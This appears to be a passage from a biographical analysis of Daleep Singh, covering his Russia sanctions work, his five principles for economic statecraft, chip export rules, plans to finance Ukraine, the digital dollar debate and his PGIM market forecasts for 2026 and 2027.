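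The United States went ahead without the change. Singh pointed out that all 27 EU leaders, including Orbán, had promised to keep the reserves frozen until the war ended in a just peace and Russia had paid for the damage. The EU had renewed its sanctions without fail for ten years, and it had as much of its own money at stake as the Americans did. He told reporters in the U.S. Department of State's *Online Press Briefing with Deputy National Security Advisor for International Economics* (2024) that if peace came before the interest had repaid the loans, Ukraine would cover the rest out of what Russia paid it.

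In December 2025 the EU replaced the freeze, which had to be renewed every six months, with an open-ended one that no single government can veto. This removed the weakness Singh had been unable to fix. The lenders could still lose out if a peace deal returned the reserves to Russia without making it pay for the damage.

### From the price cap to oil sanctions

Singh had avoided sanctioning Russian oil in 2022 because he feared a price shock, and at the end of that year the allies adopted a price cap instead. Western firms could ship or insure Russian oil only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, at first $60 a barrel for crude. Russia depended on those firms to move much of its oil, so the allies hoped it would keep selling but earn less. The United States had also released 180 million barrels from its emergency reserve.

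On 10 January 2025, ten days before Biden left office, his administration directly sanctioned Russia's oil industry, including Gazprom Neft and Surgutneftegas, two of the country's four largest producers, 183 vessels, and dozens of traders and oil service companies. It also ended the exemption for energy payments that had softened the banking sanctions since 2022.

Singh told the Atlantic Council that circumstances had changed because forecasters expected the world to produce more oil than it needed over the next year, other producers had spare capacity, and US inflation had fallen by two-thirds from its peak. The expected oil surplus is a good reason for acting when he did. Inflation is a weaker one, because he had already said in April 2024, in a speech published as CSIS's *2024 Global Development Forum* (2024), that it was down by nearly two-thirds. He did not mention that the November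 election was over, which had removed the political risk of higher petrol prices.

The sanctions' effect is hard to isolate because enforcement passed almost immediately to the Trump administration, and falling world oil prices in 2025 would have cut Russia's revenue anyway. Singh had wanted to put Ukraine in the best possible position to negotiate, but there was still no settlement by October 2025, when Trump sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers.

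### Five principles

Economic statecraft is a government's use of economic tools, such as sanctions, tariffs, loans and investment, for foreign policy ends. Singh had been asking for limits on it since before his return to the White House. His February 2024 essay for the Atlantic Council, *Forging a positive vision of economic statecraft*, called for "principles, rules, and a code of conduct", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Operationalizing a Doctrine for U.S. Economic Statecraft*. That May he said that governments had spent centuries refining a doctrine for military force and had barely begun on one for economic force.

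He gave his fullest version on 16 January 2025, in his last days in office. The text is the White House's *Deputy National Security Advisor for International Economics Remarks on U.S. Principles* (2025). His subject was restrictive measures, the tools that impose costs: sanctions, export controls, tariffs and investment restrictions. The number of people and organisations under sanctions worldwide had grown roughly tenfold since 2000, and trade restrictions had tripled in five years. He proposed five principles:

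1. Use sanctions sparingly, for a clear and achievable objective. The target should know what it did wrong and how it can win relief. Singh thought that sanctions aimed at regime change predictably fail, because an autocrat who gives up power usually faces jail or worse.
2. Match the force of a measure to its likely impact, its side effects and the uncertainty about both. Officials need to study whether the target can find substitutes and how it might hit back.
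3. Work out in advance how the measure will affect the target's decisions. The economists who design sanctions know how to hurt an economy, but someone also has to judge whether the pain will move the people in charge.
4. Coordinate as widely as possible. Allies close loopholes and make a measure look more legitimate. Banks and companies do much of the enforcement, so governments owe them clear instructions.
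5. Stay flexible. Officials should be ready to tighten, loosen or redesign a measure when it has effects they did not expect.

### How his own record measures up

Singh said that all five principles had guided the sanctions on Russia and the price cap, though often in ways the administration never made public and outsiders cannot check. On the public record, he did best on coordination. The G7 froze the reserves within about two days of the invasion and later agreed on a loan that many people had told him was impossible. The move from a price cap to direct oil sanctions is a reasonable example of flexibility, though it was slow.

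He did worst on the third principle. In 2022 he made detailed forecasts of the damage to Russia's economy, most of them too gloomy, but said much less about why that damage would change Putin's mind. The principle looks like a lesson from that experience, although he did not present it as one.

The second principle requires analysis that the government was not fully equipped to do. Singh praised the economists at the State Department and the Treasury who study sanctions, but said the United States still lacked the models to simulate a long economic conflict with a major power. The Treasury office that administers sanctions was using computer systems built in the 1970s.

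In its final weeks, the administration imposed sanctions on Venezuelan officials over a sham election, on Sudan's Rapid Support Forces over genocide and on a close aide to Orbán over corruption. Singh defended the aims but said that sanctions should also pass some test of effectiveness, and that "reasonable people can debate" whether these had. He also thought that the broad sanctions on Venezuela inherited from Trump had put Washington in a bad position.

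Kimberly Donovan, who interviewed him after the speech, asked why policymakers kept using more sanctions although Treasury Secretary Jack Lew had warned against overuse in 2016. Singh replied that great-power rivalry, political polarisation and rapid technological change, among other forces, had raised the demand for them. Donovan then asked why limits like the ones he proposed had been hard to put into practice inside the US government. He said he did not know, but suggested four possible reasons:

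- Sanctions fill the gap between going to war, which is too risky, and issuing a statement, which is too weak.
- Leaders get the political benefit of acting at once, while the worst costs arrive years later.
- A president can impose sanctions by executive order. Loans and investment need money from Congress.
- A country that holds back while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage.

For the first three reasons, the principles are unlikely to hold if they depend on officials' self-restraint. A president in a crisis will still want to act quickly and cheaply, so Singh proposed making the alternatives easier to use.

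### Money instead of penalties

Singh argued that restrictive measures would never win over countries such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which were hedging between Washington and its rivals. He wanted to offer them incentives, but found existing American agencies badly suited to providing them. The Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, was tightly restricted in richer developing countries, and about three-quarters of the countries in Latin America and the Indo-Pacific were above its income threshold. The Export-Import Bank existed to promote American exports, which might have little to do with strategy.

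He therefore proposed a strategic investment authority that could invest quickly in projects that private investors avoid because they are expensive, complicated and slow to pay off. His examples included nuclear fusion, mining and the cranes that unload ships. A separate strategic resilience reserve would work like the government's emergency oil stockpile, but hold critical minerals and specialised technological inputs.

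In September 2024 Singh described to the Atlantic Council how a new lending authority might work. If a surge in Chinese supply pushed down the price of lithium, a sound Australian producer might run out of cash and close, leaving buyers more dependent on China. An American bridging loan could keep it open until prices recovered.

He also wanted Washington to guarantee more borrowing by foreign governments, which would lower their interest rates at little cost to American taxpayers unless a borrower defaulted. For countries already in too much debt, he suggested a bargain in which creditor governments would stop taking money out of the country during a recovery period. If China or another creditor refused, the International Monetary Fund would lend to the debtor anyway and forbid it to use the money to pay the holdout.

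Singh admitted that Congress was unlikely to supply large sums, and suggested using allies and development banks to make the money go further. He was blunter about American efforts to compete in payments. The 2022 executive order on digital assets was partly meant to help the United States develop a faster way to send money across borders. By 2025, China and several partners had a working platform for payments in central bank digital currencies, and Singh called the American response "utterly lacking in ambition".

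The historian Adam Tooze saw a less friendly purpose behind the offers. In a Financial Times column republished by New Kontinent, he quoted the February 2024 essay, in which Singh urged Washington to draw non-aligned countries into its orbit and "gradually isolate China before any conflict unfolds". Tooze thought this made a future war the standard for judging American strategy. His criticism has some force, because Washington would be asking any government that accepts a loan guarantee on those terms to take a side, which the hedging countries are trying to avoid.

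### AI and the chip rules

Singh has said little about AI, and almost all of it concerns military power. In April 2024 he called AI, quantum technology and biotechnology the foundations of both economic growth and military strength. In January 2025 he added advanced chips to the list and said each could "reorder the league tables of military preeminence". He thought this was why governments were imposing more controls and letting less technology cross borders for commercial purposes.

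Singh described the mood among policymakers with a word borrowed from Jason Matheny, a former head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had worked in the Biden administration. "We're all apocaloptimists now", Singh said, meaning that people could be wildly optimistic about technology as long as it did not wipe them out. He did not say how likely he thought such a catastrophe was or propose any policy to prevent it.

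The administration described its technology controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a narrow set of technologies. Singh used the phrase in his January speech and described American restrictions as narrow and targeted. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced a rule on advanced AI chips that covered few products but most of the world. As GZERO Media (2025) explained, companies from the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy none. All other countries faced a yearly cap, even partners such as Israel, Mexico and Switzerland.

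Singh has no documented role in this rule. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the chip controls and reported that several of them saw Tarun Chhabra, of the National Security Council, as a key architect. Its account does not mention Singh. He also has no documented role in the October 2022 controls on chip sales to China. The government issued those after he had left, but Biden had approved them by early that year, when Singh was still in his first White House term. His job makes it plausible that he took part in some of the discussions, but that is only a guess.

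The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it had rescinded the January rule, after Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that it blocked legitimate sales to the rest of the world. The earlier controls on China remained, but the administration began using them as bargaining chips in trade talks.

### A Geneva Convention for economic conflict

Singh ended his January speech with three proposals for making the principles last. He wanted the government to consider bringing its scattered economic tools and experts together, perhaps under a cabinet member, as Japan had done in 2021. He also wanted more money for data, staff and war games. Finally, he wanted countries to negotiate common rules on when and how to use restrictive measures, in the spirit of the Geneva Conventions. The talks would start with allies, then include non-aligned countries and eventually adversaries.

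Including adversaries follows from his point that no country wants to hold back alone, and from his view of China. In 2022 he had said that no country was too big to sanction. He still thought so in 2025, but warned that Washington had "better know what you're getting into". China's economy was ten times the size of Russia's, and its banking sector was thirty times as large. The country held $3 trillion in foreign reserves and dominated the supply of many goods that the West needed. Singh expected any serious study to find that the United States had no decisive measure against China that would not also do enormous damage to Western democracies.

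That gives both sides a reason to want rules, but writing them would be difficult. According to Singh, China had issued the fewest formal sanctions of any major economy and relied instead on consumer boycotts, limits on tourism and plant health standards, which a government can deny are penalties. A treaty that covered only declared sanctions would restrain the United States far more than China. Singh has not explained how a treaty could cover undeclared penalties, or who would judge a breach.

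He kept making the case after leaving office. He set it out in *Foreign Affairs* in mid-2025 and discussed it that July with the radio host Kai Ryssdal in Marketplace's *The case for a US department of economic security* (2025). When Ryssdal remarked that economic warfare went back decades, Singh corrected him, saying it went back "centuries and centuries".

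## Economist at PGIM, 2022 to 2024 and since 2025

PGIM charges a fee to invest money for institutions and individuals. At the end of 2024 it managed $1.38 trillion, including $837 billion in PGIM Fixed Income, the bond business that hired Singh in June 2022. Interest rates, currencies and the risk that borrowers will not repay affect bond investors' returns, and all three depend partly on what governments and central banks do.

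Singh's team forecast growth, inflation and interest rates and assessed the prospects of individual countries. Lambert (2022) reports in *PGIM Fixed Income Names Chief Economist* that portfolio managers used this work to try to beat the market. Gregory Peters, the co-chief investment officer to whom Singh reported, said the firm hired from government because someone who had worked at the highest levels there could help managers understand the political forces moving markets.

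PGIM gave Singh a larger role when he returned after his second term at the White House. It made him vice chair as well as chief global economist, put him on the bond business's senior leadership team and asked him to build the firm's brand around the world (PGIM, 2025). In February 2026 he became the host of PGIM's podcast, *The Outthinking Investor with Daleep Singh*, with Jake Sullivan, his former superior, as the first guest.

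His public forecasts are therefore partly a service to clients and partly a way of attracting new ones. In June 2026 PGIM told investors that bond yields had reached a "strategic buy zone", according to AdvisorAnalyst's *PGIM Mid-Year 2026* (2026). That may have been good advice, but PGIM, as a bond manager, earns more in fees when clients buy bonds.

### Testimony on sanctions

Singh testified on the Russia sanctions before the Senate Banking Committee on 28 February 2023, eight months after joining PGIM. His written statement listed his former government posts but not his current employer.

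He asked the government to write down a doctrine of economic statecraft, and his own sketch included most of what became the five principles of January 2025. He also wanted sanctions to spare civilians where possible and to be sustainable for years. The sketch's main omission was the later requirement that officials predict how a measure will affect the target's decisions. Singh wrote that "getting into the mind of Putin is well outside my area of expertise."

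He also argued that sanctions lose force unless governments keep adding to them, because markets react to what they expect to happen next. This is hard to reconcile with his call for restraint, since a government that must keep adding sanctions to preserve the effect of the first ones cannot easily use them sparingly.

He argued that the worst was still to come, citing a Russian government analysis in which GDP would bottom out 8.3 to 11.9 per cent below its 2021 level. By 2024, GDP was above its 2021 level, according to official figures.

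### Bonds for Ukraine

While at PGIM, Singh also looked for ways to raise money for Ukraine without confiscating Russia's frozen reserves. The journalist Hugo Dixon had suggested that Ukraine sell "reparation bonds", backed by the compensation Russia might one day pay. Few private investors would want to rely on that compensation. In *Reparation bonds could unlock $300 billion for Ukraine*, Dixon credits Singh with the idea of dividing the bonds into layers. Governments would buy the riskiest layer and ordinary investors the safest, so Ukraine could sell the bonds at a smaller discount. The Fed's emergency facilities had used a similar structure in 2020, when the Treasury agreed to take the first losses.

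In February 2024 Singh, Dixon and the sovereign debt lawyer Lee Buchheit published a plan for Ukraine to borrow directly from G7 governments, as Axios' *How Ukraine can monetize frozen Russian assets* (2024) reported. Singh returned to the White House around the same time. The United States later proposed that the G7 create a company to issue at least $50 billion of "freedom bonds", backed by the profits on $280 billion of frozen reserves, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. proposes issuing $50B of bonds for Ukraine using frozen Russian assets*.

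Other plans for Ukraine drew on Brady bonds, which AS/COA, a business group for the Americas, credits with helping to end the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s. They worked like this:

1. Banks swapped loans that a government could not repay for new bonds with a lower face value or a lower interest rate.
2. The government bought US Treasury bonds that paid nothing until they matured, on the same date as the new bonds, and set them aside as collateral.
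3. If the government defaulted, investors could still recover their principal from the collateral at maturity, though they might lose most of the interest.

The collateral was cheap because it did not have to pay out for decades. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, a promise to pay $100 in 30 years costs about $10 today. CEPA's *Rebuilding Ukraine* proposed a variant in which rich countries would use their reserve assets at the International Monetary Fund to back Ukrainian bonds.

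Freedom bonds also put safe assets behind a weak borrower, but their backing was less secure. The collateral for a Brady bond stayed in place until the bond matured, whereas the profits on Russia's reserves would last only as long as the reserves stayed frozen. Those profits also back the loan that the G7 eventually chose.

### The case for a digital dollar

In October 2022 Singh debated Christopher Waller, a member of the Fed's Board, at Harvard about a US central bank digital currency. This is electronic money owed to the holder by the central bank, rather than by a commercial bank as with an ordinary deposit. Singh asked only for a prototype, and accepted that elected leaders might decide years later that the country did not need a digital dollar, though Harvard Law School's *Establishing a US central bank digital currency* describes him as arguing for immediate adoption.

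His argument began with sanctions. Washington can shut a country out of the dollar system because international payments usually pass through banks and messages that it can monitor. If other countries linked their digital currencies directly, they could pay each other faster, in larger amounts and with less chance of detection. In *It's Not Just the Economics*, a published speech, Singh (2022) noted that 105 countries were exploring such currencies and that China was already proposing rules for connecting them. Without a design of its own, the United States would have little say over those rules, including their privacy protections and whether they enforced sanctions.

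He cared most about the dollar's dominance, and set out how a country could lose it:

1. China offers cheaper and faster payments across borders. Sending money home from abroad cost 6 per cent on average, and Singh cited an estimate that new technology could bring this below 1 per cent.
2. More of China's trading partners price their goods in renminbi.
3. Companies in those countries keep renminbi to pay their bills.
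4. Their central banks build up renminbi reserves in case companies run short.

The dollar had overtaken the pound in roughly this order after the First World War. Waller replied that the dollar's dominance has "little to do with technology", and that a Fed account for American households would not strengthen it. He also thought companies might avoid a currency that let a foreign central bank watch their payments. If the United States wanted a digital product, he preferred a stablecoin, a privately issued token worth one dollar. He expected little benefit from that either.

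Singh conceded that China lacked almost everything that had made the dollar dominant, including an independent central bank and free movement of capital. But he said the biggest policy failures were failures of imagination, and that by the time the dollar's decline showed up in the data, it would probably be too late to stop. That makes his warning very hard to test. So far, events since the 2022 freeze give some support to Waller on reserves and to Singh on payments.

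Kitco News' *Former Biden adviser says a digital dollar could "crowd out" private cryptos* (2023) reported that Singh also told the 2023 Senate hearing a digital dollar would "crowd out" private cryptocurrencies, which he blamed for helping ransomware gangs and sanctions evaders. American policy took the opposite direction in 2025, when Trump barred federal agencies from creating a digital dollar in January and signed a law regulating stablecoins in July.

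### The forecasts for 2026

Singh expects more inflation than investors grew used to before the pandemic, largely for political reasons. In *The Old Normal with Daleep Singh* (2025), a Moody's Analytics podcast, he discussed the idea that American dominance had given way to a world like the one before the First World War. *The Year Ahead*, PGIM's set of themes for 2026, links this kind of rivalry between countries to bigger defence budgets and industrial subsidies, which mean larger deficits and more pressure on central banks to hold interest rates down. If investors think a central bank has given in, they expect higher inflation and demand more interest on long-term bonds.

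In December 2025 he said the US economy was more likely to overheat than to fall into recession. He expected growth of about 1.8 per cent and saw a risk of inflation rising back above 3 per cent, according to Cranny in *AI backlash could shape US election in 2028*. Asked what could push bond yields from 4 to 5 per cent, he named any threat to the Fed's independence, real or perceived. PGIM's *2026 Market Outlook*, published that month, was calmer and called its main scenario for the big economies "Muddle Through".

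The table follows the view through the year. The first column draws on Singh's interview and PGIM's publications, the second gives PGIM's mid-year outlook, and the third gives Singh's comments from a Dutch summary, Analist.nl's *PGIM macro-outlook* (2026).

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | About 1.8 per cent | 2.3 per cent in 2026 | Growth continues, in an "imperfect" climate for investors |
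| Inflation | Could go back above 3 per cent | 3.8 per cent in April, with a risk of going higher | A new era of global inflation |
| Interest rates | A Fed under political pressure is the main danger | Three Fed increases in 2026, then four cuts by 2028 | Central banks will probably treat rising costs as a warning |
| AI investment | $7 trillion build-out, with a risk of spending too much | A lasting boom, with no serious shortage of finance | Returns highly uncertain |

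Singh was right about inflation, but partly because the war with Iran, which he had not predicted, drove up energy prices after it began early in 2026. He had asked investors to imagine a different geopolitical shock, a Russian attack on a country near NATO. Still, inflation excluding food and energy was 3.3 per cent in April, which gives his overheating argument some support.

Growth seems to have been stronger than he expected. PGIM had raised its forecast by June. In October, Prasad and Riveros (2026) judged in *A global economic recovery built on shaky foundations* that the American economy looked healthy while other economies did not.

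His warning about the Fed is harder to judge. He had said that a new chair who seemed too close to the White House would push up borrowing costs. PGIM instead expected Kevin Warsh, who took over from Powell, to raise rates to defend the Fed's credibility. According to Brooks (2026), in *Lessons from 2026*, the Fed did not soften its tone in November when oil prices fell, and inflation-adjusted interest rates jumped. Investors faced a Fed that was tougher than they expected, rather than more obedient to the White House. The Swiss bank UBS forecast two more increases and a peak near 4.5 per cent, according to Tan (2026), in *Investing in 2027*. PGIM's three increases would have brought rates close to that level sooner.

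### The outlook for 2027

Singh's main scenario for the Middle East is a long stalemate in which the United States and Iran try to wear each other down. He expects oil to cost $90 to $120 a barrel, with the top of the range close to the 2022 peak, and well over $120 if full-scale war resumes. This forecast looks less certain after oil prices fell in November, but International Business Times' *Oil Futures For 2027 Have Jumped Almost 20%* (2026) reported that the US energy agency had raised its own forecasts in October.

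He also expects Trump to govern more by executive order if Congress is deadlocked, and to raise the average US tariff from about 10 per cent towards 15 per cent. Americans import goods worth roughly a tenth of GDP, so five extra percentage points would cost about half a per cent of GDP if they kept buying the same amount. That would raise prices once, but it would cause lasting inflation only if companies and workers came to expect further increases. Singh thinks central banks will be watching for this.

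Other forecasters disagree about how long high inflation will last. UBS expects it to ease in the United States in 2027. But economists polled by Reuters in October had raised their 2027 inflation forecasts for 31 of 50 economies, according to International Business Times' *Conflicts Around the World Continue* (2026).

Singh considers France the weakest borrower in Europe. It now pays a larger premium over German bonds than Italy or Greece does. He expects France to avoid a full crisis with some leniency from the EU. But fixed-rate mortgages protect French households from rising bond yields, so voters may feel little urgency about the budget.

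### AI, jobs and investment

In the December 2025 interview, Singh predicted that AI would displace white-collar workers and that their anger would push politicians in both parties to slow or restrict its use before the 2028 election. He doubted that candidates would keep removing rules for technology companies once voters were losing jobs. He expected "a productivity boom" after this disruption.

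He did not say how many jobs would be lost or when the boom would arrive. The economy still looked healthy in October 2026, which suggests there had been no mass displacement by then, although a few professions could have suffered severe losses that national figures did not show. He had also listed a tightening labour market among his reasons to fear overheating, so he apparently did not expect large losses at first.

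US growth in 2026 is weak evidence for a productivity boom. PGIM calculated that business spending on information-processing equipment was adding 0.83 percentage points to growth in January, close to the 0.93 points it added at the height of the dot-com boom. But productivity rises only if workers use that equipment to produce more per hour.

Economists disagree about whether they will. Fitzgerald and Massoud reported in June that Goldman Sachs's chief economist was optimistic about AI's effect on growth (*Goldman's chief economist optimistic on AI impact on growth*, 2026). Robin Brooks is more sceptical. He calls the investment wave a bubble and reports that doubts about AI's effect on growth and productivity were building through the year.

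Singh has continued to discuss AI as a matter of state power. PGIM points out in its notes for his podcast episode "Chip Craze" that the chips behind the AI boom also guide precision weapons, and asks how governments' efforts to secure chip supplies will affect investors.

Singh's tone on AI investment changed during 2026. In June PGIM said that the largest cloud companies could pay for most of the building from their own cash, and that reliable electricity was the tightest limit. By November Singh was warning that companies were selling so many bonds to finance AI that they were competing with governments for savings. UBS still expected global AI spending to rise by 40 per cent to $1.4 trillion in 2027, but it had become more cautious about shares.

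His doubts about returns are consistent with his forecast of a productivity boom, because companies can build too much and lose their investors' money while everyone else benefits from cheap computing. Telecoms firms did something similar in the late 1990s, when they laid cables that outlasted many of the firms. A similar result would be bad for PGIM's clients, who may own the bonds that pay for the data centres, even if Singh turned out to be right about productivity.
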